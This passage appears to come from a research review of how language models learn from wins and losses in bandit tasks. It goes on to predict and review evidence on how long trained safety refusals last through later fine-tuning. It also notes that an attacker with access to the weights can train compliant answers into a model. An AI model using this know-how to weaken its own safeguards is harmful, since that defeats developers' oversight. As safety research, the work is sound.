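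Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformer networks from scratch to earn as much as possible in randomly generated tasks of this kind. With their weights frozen after training, these networks earned more than Claude or people and showed the same asymmetries. Schubert and colleagues interpret the bias as a rational strategy in such tasks. But Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, showed that fitting two constant rates to an unbiased Bayesian learner also produces both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias. The Bayesian learner gives wins and losses equal weight, but its learning rate shrinks as evidence accumulates. If it starts by treating all win probabilities as equally likely, its rate is 1/3 for a machine's first outcome, 1/4 for the second and 1/12 for the tenth. Late losses therefore rarely make it switch, and a model with constant rates can fit this behavior with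 a small α−. The trained networks may behave much like this Bayesian learner, in which case their apparent bias could come from the fitting.

### Later models and losses

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two planets for 100 trials. In one version, both planets paid out 25% of the time. In the second version, one planet paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. At the least random sampling setting, the models switched planets after 1% to 10% of losses. Even when the planets were equally good, the models chose the same planet in at least 80% of trials in 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model.

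The team fitted a single learning rate for wins and losses, so the analysis cannot show whether the models learned less from losses than from wins. The estimated rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33. Another parameter, β, sets how consistently a learner picks the option with the higher value. In all but one condition, its estimate was almost exactly 5, the upper limit the team had set. The team's explanation is that the models learned slowly and chose almost deterministically.

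This explanation works better when one planet is clearly superior. If a planet that pays 75% of the time has a value of 0.75 and the other is still at its starting value of 0, β = 5 implies a switch on about 2% of trials. When both planets pay 25% of the time, the values would be nearer 0.25 and 0, and the implied switch rate rises to about 22%. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. The fitted model therefore seems to lack something, perhaps a higher limit on β or a habit term. The team proposes adding a repetition term in future work to check whether the estimates at the limit are genuine.

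A month later, the same team tested newer models on a task in which the better planet kept changing. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used three pairs of win probabilities: 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, and 20% and 80%. The probabilities changed once seven of the last ten choices had favoured the target planet, or after 16 trials. The pairs followed either a fixed cycle or a random order. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times. Each model played 200 games of 250 trials under each schedule.

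All three models stayed with a planet after more than 93% of wins. They switched after losses much less often than people did in the comparison data. This time the team fitted separate learning rates for wins and losses, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

| Learner and schedule | Switches after a loss | α+ | α− | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 |
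| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 |
| People | 49.5% | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 switched after losses almost equally often, but only GPT-5.2 had clearly unequal learning rates. The strong positivity bias of the 2024 studies therefore does not appear in every later model. DeepSeek's α− was close to zero under both schedules, while its α+ was three times as large under the fixed schedule as under the random one. In a version of the learning model where each outcome also moved the unchosen planet's value the opposite way, α+ was nearly the same under both schedules (0.47 and 0.52), and α− stayed at about 0.02. DeepSeek's small α− is thus a much more stable finding than the size of its α+. However, neither version had a habit term, so the small α− could still reflect a tendency to repeat choices rather than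 weak learning from losses.

Wang, Ward and Zhang warn against taking the rates literally, because a large α+ may reflect quick recognition that the planets have changed, which a model with constant rates cannot represent.

### Three ways to stay after a loss

Fitted learning rates can differ between studies even when the behaviour is similar, because a learner can stay with a losing option for at least three reasons. It may learn little from losses, it may almost always pick the option with the higher value, or it may repeat its choices out of habit. In the table, a learner wins three times with option A and then loses with it. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both options start with a value of 0.5, and α+ is 0.2 throughout. The habit follows the gradual rule from the human studies, with τ = 0.5 and habit strength φ.

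| Learner | α− | β | φ | Switches after the first loss | Switches after a second loss in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 28% | 56% |
| Weak learning from losses | 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 9% | 10% |
| Near-deterministic choice | 0.2 | 24 | 0 | 9% | 64% |
| Habit | 0.2 | 10 | 1.4 | 9% | 25% |

Each of the last three learners differs from the baseline in one parameter, and all of them switch equally often after the first loss. They differ after a second loss, which pushes A's value below B's for the near-deterministic learner. That learner then usually switches, while the learner with a small α− hardly reacts. An overall rate of switching after losses combines these cases.

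The March analysis had no separate learning rate for negative feedback (α−), so only slow learning in general or a high β could explain low switching. In the 2024 and April analyses, a small α− could explain it, but none of them included habit as a possible explanation. The three sets of results are therefore compatible as descriptions of behaviour, but they do not establish a common cause.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that helps separate habit from belief. A player samples four buttons to find the one that most often shows red, and up to three may be unavailable on each round. When the player's favourite is unavailable, they have to pick another, and that pick shows whether the evidence is guiding their choice. Sampling earns no reward, so the task can't be used to estimate the learning rates α+ and α−,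 but a reward task could also make some buttons unavailable.

### When negative feedback has a larger effect

Austin, Suleman and Cheung reported what looks like the opposite asymmetry in *Semantic Bandits* (August 2026). They gave OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, or of −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options are the same in both versions, but the models generally explored more when the rewards were negative.

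To separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size, the team fixed the model's first choice, reported a single reward between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched to something else. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative. The size of the reward had no consistent effect. Gemini showed the difference only in a clothing-recommendation task with realistic option names. The evidence is preliminary because each condition had only 10 or 20 runs.

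Austin and colleagues fitted no learning rates, and their result does not require a large α−. They suggest that models evaluate rewards relative to the scale expected from their training text. A delta-rule learner whose options all start at a value of 0 behaves similarly, even with equal learning rates. With α = 0.2, a first reward of +1 raises the chosen option's value to 0.2, above the untried options, and a first reward of −1 lowers it to −0.2, below them. Even a very small α− would put the chosen option below the others, and a near-deterministic learner would then switch to another option.

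The timing of the loss also matters. In the August test, the negative reward was the only recorded outcome, whereas in the two-planet games most losses followed earlier outcomes, often including wins. A model could therefore abandon an option that loses on the first try but keep returning to one that has won before. A negative reward alone does not guarantee a switch, since DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed with the same option after nearly all its losses of 100 coins.

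The names of the options can affect choices as much as the rewards do. When the team named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen and OLMo lost between 71% and 100% of the reward they would have lost by always choosing the worst option. A fit that starts every option at the same value would not account for the expectations these names create and might attribute their effects to the learning rates.

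Negative feedback can also make in-context learning worse. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort texts into as many as 150 categories and told them only whether each answer was right. Models did not learn effectively when the prompt contained all their past answers, but they learned well when it contained only the correct ones. Part of the difference is that mistakes carry less information. With 77 categories, a correct answer identifies the right category, while a wrong answer rules out only one. That explains why mistakes would help little, but not why including them prevented effective learning. The models may have imitated the wrong answers even though they were marked wrong. When mistakes were included, showing a random subset of past answers partly restored learning.

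*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave too much weight to advice that opposed their first answer, but not to advice that supported it, which is the reverse of a confirmation bias. A model may therefore respond quite differently to an adviser's disagreement than to a loss in a game.

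### The effect of written reasoning

The March study allowed the models one token per answer, which left no room for written reasoning. Other experiments suggest that reasoning affects how models choose. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning before each choice. Reasoning made the models explore in a more human-like way, with some random choices and some aimed at options they knew little about. In a simple task with fixed rewards, they reached human levels of both kinds of exploration, but they still explored less effectively than people when the rewards of four options drifted over time.

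In the button task of Guiomar and colleagues, longer reasoning helped models use evidence much more than it helped them gather it. It reduced the loss in success rate from poor final decisions by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by 3.0 points. A fitted α− may therefore describe a model at one reasoning length better than it describes the model in general.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

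These results don't measure how preference training treats penalized responses. In the choice tasks, a loss is a line of text in the prompt, and deleting that line removes its influence on the model's next choice. In preference training, a penalty changes the model's parameters, so it can affect answers to every later prompt, including prompts that never mention it.

The sizes of the two effects also depend on different things. The gradient for a penalized response doesn't depend on how the model reacts to reports of failure. A negative update could therefore sharply lower the probability of one of DeepSeek-V3.2's responses, even though the model's α− in the planet game is near zero.

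The bias in the prompt need not come from preference training either. The seven models in the detailed *CogBench* comparison included a version of Llama 2 without chat training, and Schubert and colleagues' small networks were trained without human preference data. The 2025 study suggests that preference training may cause the excessive weight on opposing advice by teaching models to defer to users, but it did not test this. *CogBench* found that models trained with human feedback behaved more like people overall, but that comparison combined ten measures, so it does not show whether the training changed the optimism bias.

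The two kinds of learning could still interact when agents are trained on their own attempts at long tasks. An agent that keeps repeating a failed approach within an attempt seldom produces the alternative that a reward could reinforce. Its weak response to failure in the prompt would then affect which responses receive positive updates, even if the objective weighted rewards and penalties equally.

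## What unequal learning rates predict about lasting safety behaviour

The delta rule predicts both how fast a learner picks up a behaviour and how long that behaviour lasts after its feedback stops. For a model that refuses dangerous requests, the rule implies that refusals trained by reward and refusals trained by penalty should fade at very different speeds. The difference depends partly on the sizes of α+ and α−, but more on how often the learner tries the suppressed behaviour.

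### Where a learned value settles

Suppose a behaviour earns a reward of 1 with probability p and otherwise earns 0. Under the delta rule with two rates, the average change in its value Q per trial is

pα+(1 − Q) − (1 − p)α−Q

This equals zero at the resting point already given for learners with two rates:

Q* = α+p / (α+p + α−(1 − p))

Suppose a grader should always reward a refusal but makes mistakes and rewards it only 80% of the time. If the learning rates are equal, the refusal's value settles at 0.80, whatever their size. With α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, it settles at 0.24/0.26 = 0.92, and with the rates swapped, at 0.08/0.14 = 0.57. The larger α+ thus removes most of the effect of the grader's mistakes, while the larger α− increases it.

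*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* gives an example in which biased learning makes an option that gives a reward 60% of the time seem to give one 70% of the time. The formula produces this result when α+ is about 1.6 times α−.

The two rates also determine how fast the value approaches its resting point. On each trial, the gap between the average value and Q* shrinks by the fraction α+p + α−(1 − p), which is 26% in the first case and 14% with the rates swapped. Starting from zero, the average value after five trials is 0.72 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Unequal rates can provably separate two options better, but *Three heads are better than two* points out that the proof concerns where the values end up, whereas performance in a real task also depends on the values along the way.

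### Which rate governs forgetting

If rewards stop altogether, every trial is a disappointment, and each one multiplies the value by 1 − α−. The number of trials needed to halve the value is

ln 2 / −ln(1 − α−)

This half-life is 6.6 trials for α− = 0.1 and 1.9 trials for α− = 0.3. So a learner with a positivity bias picks up a rewarded behaviour quickly and loses it slowly, although α+ does not affect how fast it loses the behaviour.

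When punishment stops, α+ rather than α− sets how fast its effect fades. If a penalty counts as −1 and no penalty as 0, a thoroughly punished behaviour has a value near −1, so each unpunished attempt turns out better than expected and raises that value. With α+ = 0.3, the half-life of the effect is 1.9 attempts. A positivity bias therefore makes suppression by punishment much less durable, counted in attempts, than encouragement by reward.

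But a learner attempts a punished behaviour far less often than a rewarded one. If it tries the punished behaviour on 1% of opportunities, it needs about 190 opportunities to make 1.9 attempts.

That figure assumes a fixed 1% rate of attempts, but a learner that chooses by softmax tries the behaviour more often as its value recovers. Consider two learners that can either refuse a request or comply. After training with rewards, the first assigns a value of 1 to refusing and 0 to complying. After training with penalties, the second assigns 0 to refusing and −1 to complying. With β = 4.6, both refuse 99% of the time. Then all feedback stops, and every outcome counts as 0.

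The first learner refuses almost every time and almost always receives less reward than it predicted. After seven refusals, the value of refusing has fallen to 0.48 and the refusal rate to 90%. The second learner goes 100 opportunities on average before it first complies, which raises the value of complying to −0.7. Its refusal rate drops to 90% only after it complies again, about 26 opportunities later. The table gives the average number of opportunities before the refusal rate falls to 90% or 91%.

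| α+ | α− | Refusals trained by reward | Refusals trained by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | 285 |

Refusals trained by penalty last much longer in every row, including the one with a strong positivity bias. Refusals trained by reward would need an α− of about 0.006, a fiftieth of α+, to match the 126 opportunities in the first row. Unless the rates are that unequal, refusals trained by penalty last longer because attempts are scarce.

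These half-lives assume constant learning rates, but the rate of the Bayesian learner that Godara studied falls with experience. After 20 rewards in a row, that learner's estimate takes 22 failures to halve, and after 80 rewards it takes 82. A falling rate therefore lets longer training protect a behaviour in a way that a constant rate cannot.

The metaplastic model in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* has a similar effect. It stores each value in many two-state synapses, and repeated rewards move the strong synapses into deeper states that are harder to reverse. With the paper's settings, the chance that a failure flips a synapse falls from 0.52 in the shallowest state to about 0.14 in the deepest.

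### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the hot stove effect, which results from trying an option too few times. A learner that repeats what has worked stops sampling options that began badly, so it never finds out that some are better than they first seemed. It keeps trying options that first seemed better than they are, and the further trials correct the error. Denrell and March argue that this imbalance in sampling can produce what looks like a dislike of risk or novelty.

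*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that learners can come to underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. In one example, a learner samples an option twice and averages the payoffs, which have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If that average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise it takes one. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% are below zero. This happens because a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 on average after ten more samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more.

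Denrell proved the same result for the delta rule with a single learning rate. With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, a first outcome of +1 or −1 moves the value to 0.2 or −0.2. Suppose later outcomes average zero, and the learner samples ten more after a good start but only one more after a bad start. The positive value then falls to 0.02, while the negative value only rises to −0.16. So a lasting effect of bad outcomes is not evidence of a large α−. In Denrell's model, even ideal Bayesian learners, whose beliefs are right on average, mostly end up too pessimistic when they sample less after a bad start.

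Developers want models to keep avoiding harmful behaviour after safety training, but mistaken penalties can make them avoid harmless behaviour too. A model penalized for answering a harmless question that sounds dangerous may stop producing the answer that could have earned a reward. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces this effect, but also makes learners stay longer with options that are bad.

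How likely the effect is also depends on whether the learner sees the outcome of the action not taken, according to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested such feedback in a task where one option gradually improved for some people and worsened for others. When people saw only the outcomes of their own choices, they later picked the better option 44% of the time if the option had improved and 67% of the time if it had worsened. When they saw the outcomes of both options, the figures were 52% and 64%. Seeing both outcomes roughly halved the gap but did not close it, so missing feedback is only part of the reason people are slow to notice improvement.

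### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Experiments on avoidance show the same process over longer periods. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a light warned rodents of a shock about ten seconds later. At first the animals could not escape. The experimenters then let them jump a barrier to safety and switched off the shocks at the same moment. The animals still learned to jump faster over the first 20 trials, and they kept jumping for many more. It took about 270 trials before they routinely stayed past the time when the shock used to come.

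A simulated learner behaved the same way. It divided the interval between light and shock into a series of states, and past shocks had given each state a negative value. Jumping as soon as the light came on kept the learner out of the later states, so their values hardly changed. Occasionally it jumped late, found the next state harmless and raised that state's value slightly. The jumps came later and later until they stopped. When the simulation blocked the jump, the learner had to pass through every state and lost its aversion much faster. Partial recovery of the values was enough for the learner to begin exploring on its own.

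Moutoussis and colleagues infer from this that avoidance can greatly slow the correction of a false belief but cannot strengthen one, because every lapse in avoidance provides some evidence of safety. They therefore look for other causes of anxieties that grow without any new harm.

Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, tested whether avoidance disappears once fear has gone. In the first experiment, 20 people learned that a blue lamp meant an electric shock and that clicking a red button cancelled it. The researchers then took away both the button and the shocks. Fear rose sharply at first, then faded over 8 or 12 harmless presentations of the lamp. When the button came back, people clicked it again, though less often than before. When it was removed again, they once more rated the lamp as more dangerous. Clicking had no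 downside, so people had little reason to find out whether they still needed it. Training may likewise do little to discourage a model from refusing if it never penalizes unnecessary refusals.

We can't tell from persistent avoidance alone which part of the learning process causes it. In *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared ordinary laboratory rats with an anxious strain that keeps pressing a lever long after the shocks have ended. They could simulate the anxious strain by changing three parameters of a reinforcement learning model: its tendency to explore, its tendency to repeat earlier actions, and the learning rate for its predictions. The learning rate mainly affected how quickly avoidance faded. But Sugawara and Katahira found that a habit term similar to the tendency to repeat actions accounts for much of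 the apparent positivity bias in people.

Avoiding punishment can also bring rewards. Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, gave rats two levers that both prevented shocks, one of which also produced a five-second sound. The rats preferred the lever with the sound, even in a test without shocks. The sound had come to signal safety, so it worked as a reward. Behaviour that began as a response to punishment can depend partly on reward. Safety training may mix the two similarly when it penalizes a harmful answer and rewards a polite refusal.

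*The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) compared avoiding losses with pursuing gains. People drew balls from two identical bags, after a rigged start designed to make one bag look better. The false impression did not last when the outcomes were gains or nothing, but when they were losses or nothing, people showed signs of a lasting bias in their choices and in their estimates of the odds. The sampling account alone predicts no such difference, since only the relative value of the bags should matter. However, gains and losses were tested in separate experiments, which weakens the comparison.

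### Learning from rewards alone

In the half-life formula, a rewarded behaviour lasts forever if α− is zero. Researchers on learning automata studied a similar case decades ago. A learning automaton keeps a probability for each action and adjusts it based on successes and failures. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the linear reward-inaction rule, under which a success moves the chosen action's probability p to p + α(1 − p) and a failure changes nothing.

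This rule always ends with one action at a probability of 1, sometimes the wrong one. Smaller steps make that error rarer. If an action starts at 50% and succeeds four times in a row, its probability rises to 88% with α = 0.3 but only to 56% with α = 0.03, so later evidence can affect the outcome far more. Training a language model only on rewarded answers reduces the variety of its answers by a similar process.

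Once the probability that a reward-only automaton chooses an action reaches 1, it never chooses another, even when that action fails. Rules that also respond to penalties have no such absorbing states, according to *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (2015). *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* (2022) states that the long-run behaviour of rules without absorbing states does not depend on where they start. It recommends these rules for changing environments and absorbing rules for fixed ones.

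A delta-rule learner can also get stuck, though less severely, when α− is small but not zero. In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024) simulated pairs of agents that observed each other's choices and rewards. In a rich environment, one option gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 70%. Agents with equal learning rates eventually chose the better option with an average probability of 0.85. Agents that learned nine times as fast from confirming outcomes as from disconfirming ones reached only 0.69, because some of them never clearly preferred the better option. A strong bias did not cause this harm in poor environments, where the options gave rewards 30% and 10% of the time. Making choices more random kept the two agents from settling into different habits, but biased pairs still did worse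 than unbiased ones in the rich environment.

A model that has locked into refusing dangerous requests will keep refusing them after the rewards stop, provided that it also doesn't learn from failures in later training. Lock-in makes a model that refuses everything equally hard to correct.

### Extinction leaves the old learning in place

In the delta rule, a value that has risen to 1 and faded back to 0 is the same as one that stayed at 0. Animals and people learn differently. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) reviews evidence that extinction adds a second memory, which inhibits the first without erasing it. A person who has stopped fearing a signal has learned that it can mean either danger or safety, and the context determines which memory prevails.

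Carpenter and colleagues describe three ways an extinguished fear can return. It can return when the person meets the signal outside the setting where extinction took place (renewal), after time has passed (spontaneous recovery), or after the person experiences the original harm again without any warning signal (reinstatement). Varying the settings and stimuli during extinction reduces renewal, which suggests that narrow training produces narrow safety learning.

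A model of lasting behaviour would need at least two numbers per behaviour, one for the original learning and one for the later learning that inhibits it, and a rule for which one applies in a given context.

### Predictions for refusals

The first six predictions below follow from the delta rule with softmax choice, and the seventh comes from research on extinction. None of the works cited so far applies these ideas to refusals in language models, so the predictions are original to this reference. They compare two models that refuse equally often at the start, one trained by rewarding refusals and the other by penalizing harmful answers.

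1. Suppose that later training samples a model's own answers to dangerous requests but no longer rewards refusals or penalizes compliance. Refusals trained by reward should then fade sooner than refusals trained by penalty.
2. The difference should grow with the starting refusal rate. From 99%, the refusal rate falls to about 90% after 7 opportunities in the first model and 126 in the second, with α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1. From 99.9%, it takes about 11 and 1,160.
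3. Refusals trained by reward should fade gradually and at a similar pace in repeated runs. Refusals trained by penalty should hold steady and then weaken quickly, at times that vary widely between runs. With a starting refusal rate of 99%, 37% of runs would contain no compliant answer in the first 100 opportunities, and 5% would contain none in the first 300.
4. More random sampling should shorten the life of refusals trained by penalty. So should inducing the model to comply and leaving the answer unpenalized, which corresponds to blocking the jump in the avoidance experiments.
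5. Training that directly supplies compliant answers and rewards them should reverse the order. With α+ = 0.3, two such examples lower the refusal rate from 99% to 90% in the model trained by reward and to 48% in the model trained by penalty. A reward for complying is more surprising to a learner that expects a penalty, so it produces a larger prediction error.
6. If α+ is larger than α−, a grader that sometimes fails to reward a good refusal should do little damage. If α− is larger, the same mistakes should leave the refusal much weaker from the start.
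7. Refusals that have faded may return in contexts unlike those of the later training, and suppressed harmful answers may return in contexts unlike those of the safety training.

Only the sixth prediction depends on which rate is larger. The first four follow mainly from how often the model tries each behaviour, so confirming them would not show that a language model has unequal learning rates. Experiments that measure whether trained refusals persist provide a partial test.

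### Where the analogy may fail

α+ and α− are not parameters of DPO or PPO. A researcher could fit them to a model's behaviour over the course of training, but the fitted values would depend on the objective, the optimizer, the prompts and the starting probabilities. The same model could have a large α+ for one response and a small one for another.

A more basic problem is that a policy does not store values. The delta rule distinguishes a learner with values of 1 and 0 from one with values of 0 and −1, and the first and fifth predictions depend on that distinction. But a softmax depends only on the difference between its logits. If refusing and complying were the only outputs and their logits the only parameters, the two learners would have identical policies and would respond identically to any further training on the policy. In a real network, training history can still matter, because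 rewards for refusing and penalties for particular harmful answers have different effects on other responses and on the model's internal representations. The delta rule does not predict the size or direction of these differences.

Stopping the rewards also has a different effect in GRPO, where a group of refusals that all earn 0 produces no update. PPO comes closer to the delta rule, because its value function still predicts a reward and gives the first unrewarded refusals a negative advantage. But the value function soon learns to predict zero reward, and the advantage is then no longer negative. If this happens quickly, the refusals may lose little probability. A KL penalty can also preserve the refusals, provided that the reference model already refuses.

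In the delta rule, the value of complying changes only when the learner complies, but gradient updates to a language model also change parameters that every prompt shares. Training on harmless coding questions could therefore weaken refusals even with no dangerous requests in the data, and training on one refusal could strengthen many others. These changes could occur even if the model rarely complies with dangerous requests.

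Later fine-tuning can work without the model attempting a compliant answer itself. A developer, or an attacker with access to the weights, can supply compliant answers and train the model to imitate them, however unlikely the model was to write them. This resembles an experiment that shows people the outcomes of options they did not choose, except that it also makes the unchosen option more likely. If both models start with a 1% chance of giving the supplied answer, the push on that answer's logit is 0.99 in each, so the reversal in the fifth prediction need not appear.

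The effect of scarce attempts does carry over to later on-policy training. If that training rewards only compliance, GRPO makes no update from a group of answers that are all refusals. For a model that refuses 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight are like this. When a group contains a single compliant answer, that answer gets a weight of +2.65, so the change can be abrupt once it starts. This protection depends on the refusal rate at the time, not on whether rewards or penalties produced that rate.

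## Evidence on whether trained refusals last

No published study appears to have trained the same refusal by reward in some models and by penalty in others, then measured how much of it survived later training. Existing studies vary the wording of the refusals, the amount of safety data or the kind of later training. They show that refusals often fade even when the later data are harmless, and identify several causes that a comparison of reward and penalty would have to hold constant.

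### Stock refusals and tailored ones

In the largest recent study, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suspected that refusals fade because models answer every dangerous request with nearly the same sentence. In one sample, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful prompts opened with the same words. Their method, NEST, trains models on responses that explain what is harmful about the particular request.

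Researchers trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, pairing the harmful ones with different kinds of safe answer. They then trained each model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after the second round of training, with the rise in percentage points in brackets.

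| Model | Stock refusals | A chat model's usual answers | Tailored explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% to 74.8% (25.6) | 46.5% to 63.8% (17.3) | 28.8% to 58.7% (29.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% to 86.5% (62.6) | 18.3% to 73.2% (54.9) | 10.5% to 70.1% (59.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% to 79.8% (38.0) | 37.7% to 68.7% (31.0) | 35.1% to 60.6% (25.5) |

Tailored explanations gave the lowest rate of harm at both stages for all three models. The evidence that their effect also lasts longer is weaker, because the harm rate rose least with them only on Llama, and on Qwen it rose most. A model that starts out safer has more room to get worse, so neither the final harm rate nor the rise is a fair measure of retention by itself.

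A further test trained Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems after its safety training. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with tailored ones, so the tailored refusals lasted clearly better. But the base model scored 43% before any safety training, because the measure counts any reply that fails to provide the harmful content as a refusal. Both models ended below that level, so the mathematics training did more than undo the safety training, perhaps by making the models better at following instructions of any kind.

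Stock refusals also produce much larger updates than tailored ones. On matched prompts, the gradient for a stock refusal was eight times as long, and about as long as the gradient for an unrelated fixed sentence. The softmax formula predicts such large gradients for text to which the model assigns low probability. Zhang and colleagues found that safety answers with a higher probability under the original model generally lasted better, but the correlation was only 0.28 when they pooled all their settings.

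The narrowness of a stock refusal may matter as much as its improbability. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how supervised training changes the probability of a safe response. One part of it depends only on the model's current state. Let a be the probability that the response will be safe, p_i the probability of next token i in responses that turn out safe, and q_i the same for unsafe ones. In the simplest case, where safe and unsafe responses begin with different tokens and training in one context affects no other, this part is proportional to

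−a Σ p_i² + (1 − a) Σ q_i²

Suppose a is 0.9 and unsafe responses begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. If every safe response begins with the same token, the expression is −0.89. If safe responses also begin with any of ten tokens, it is −0.08, about an eleventh as large. A positive update lowers the likeliest alternatives most, so later training on unrelated text has the strongest downward effect on a single phrase that holds nearly all the probability.

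Huang and colleagues tested whether trained refusals last in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using four sets of safety data that ranged from one fixed template to deliberately varied styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster during later training, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

All of these supervised runs used only positive updates, so they do not show whether penalties would have done better. The theory suggests that when a model already refuses most requests, penalizing an unlikely harmful answer should squeeze probability towards the model's most likely output, which may be a stock refusal. Many such penalties could make refusals narrower and therefore less durable, but this is a conjecture because the theory does not yet cover preference training.

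Zhang and colleagues ran DPO on three other models, then followed it with supervised training on ordinary instructions. After DPO with standard preference pairs, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 0.06% of requests. After the later training, it gave them to 75.4%. The rate rose from 7.6% to 48.5% for Vicuna-7B and from 66.3% to 86.8% for Alpaca-7B. Using pairs that favoured tailored responses instead lowered the final rates by only two to four percentage points. A near-perfect refusal rate after training with both rewards and penalties therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals will last. These results aren't comparable with the supervised ones because the two sets of runs started from different models and used different safety data.

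### The amount of safety data and its similarity to later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether refusals fade faster when the later fine-tuning data resemble the safety data. They trained Llama-2 base models on 52,000 chat examples mixed with up to 7,774 safe responses to harmful prompts. For each later task, they chose the safety examples most similar to the task's data, the least similar, or a random set, measuring similarity by comparing internal representations.

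The study includes a control that most retention studies lack, a model that received the same later training but no safety data. The difference between a safety-trained model and this control shows how much of the safety training's benefit is left. The table shows this calculation for Llama-2-7B after later training on 52,000 ordinary instructions. The percentages are the share of responses that were unsafe.

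| Safety examples | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Benefit before | Benefit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% | | |
| 1,000, random | 21.7% | 56.3% | 41.7 points | None |
| 5,000, random | 6.7% | 41.3% | 56.7 points | 14.0 points (25%) |
| All 7,774 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 60.0 points | 23.0 points (38%) |

Training on 1,000 safety examples made the model much safer at first, but none of that benefit remained after later training on another task. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity to the later task. With 5,000 examples, the rate of unsafe responses after the same later training was 44.7% for the most similar safety data and 39.7% for the least similar.

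The less similar data did better in seven of eight such comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter model. On Llama-2-13B, the gap was 10.3 points (80.3% against 70.0%) after later training on summaries of conversations. But the two kinds of 13B model already differed by 6.3 points on average before any later training, so much of that gap may be unrelated to retention.

More safety data does not always slow the decline. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reviews experiments from 2024 in which Ji and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of safe responses and then on unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster. Ji and colleagues call the two kinds of data "positive" and "negative", but both stages used positive updates, so the experiments did not compare reward with penalty. Huang and colleagues likewise found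 that training on opposing data quickly returned safety to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted.

These results are compatible with those of Hsiung and colleagues, who measured what was left after a fixed amount of mostly unrelated training. They are harder to reconcile with Godara's Bayesian learner, in which longer training protects a behaviour.

### Safety training with and without penalties

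Few studies compare safety training methods on the same models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compares supervised training, supervised training on responses that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). ORPO combines supervised training on the preferred response with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one, so it uses penalties as well as positive updates. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of disguised harmful requests that succeeded, and the second is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refused.

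| Model | Before training | Supervised | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5%, 6.0% | 47.8%, 59.6% | 45.3%, 42.8% | 21.8%, 34.4% |
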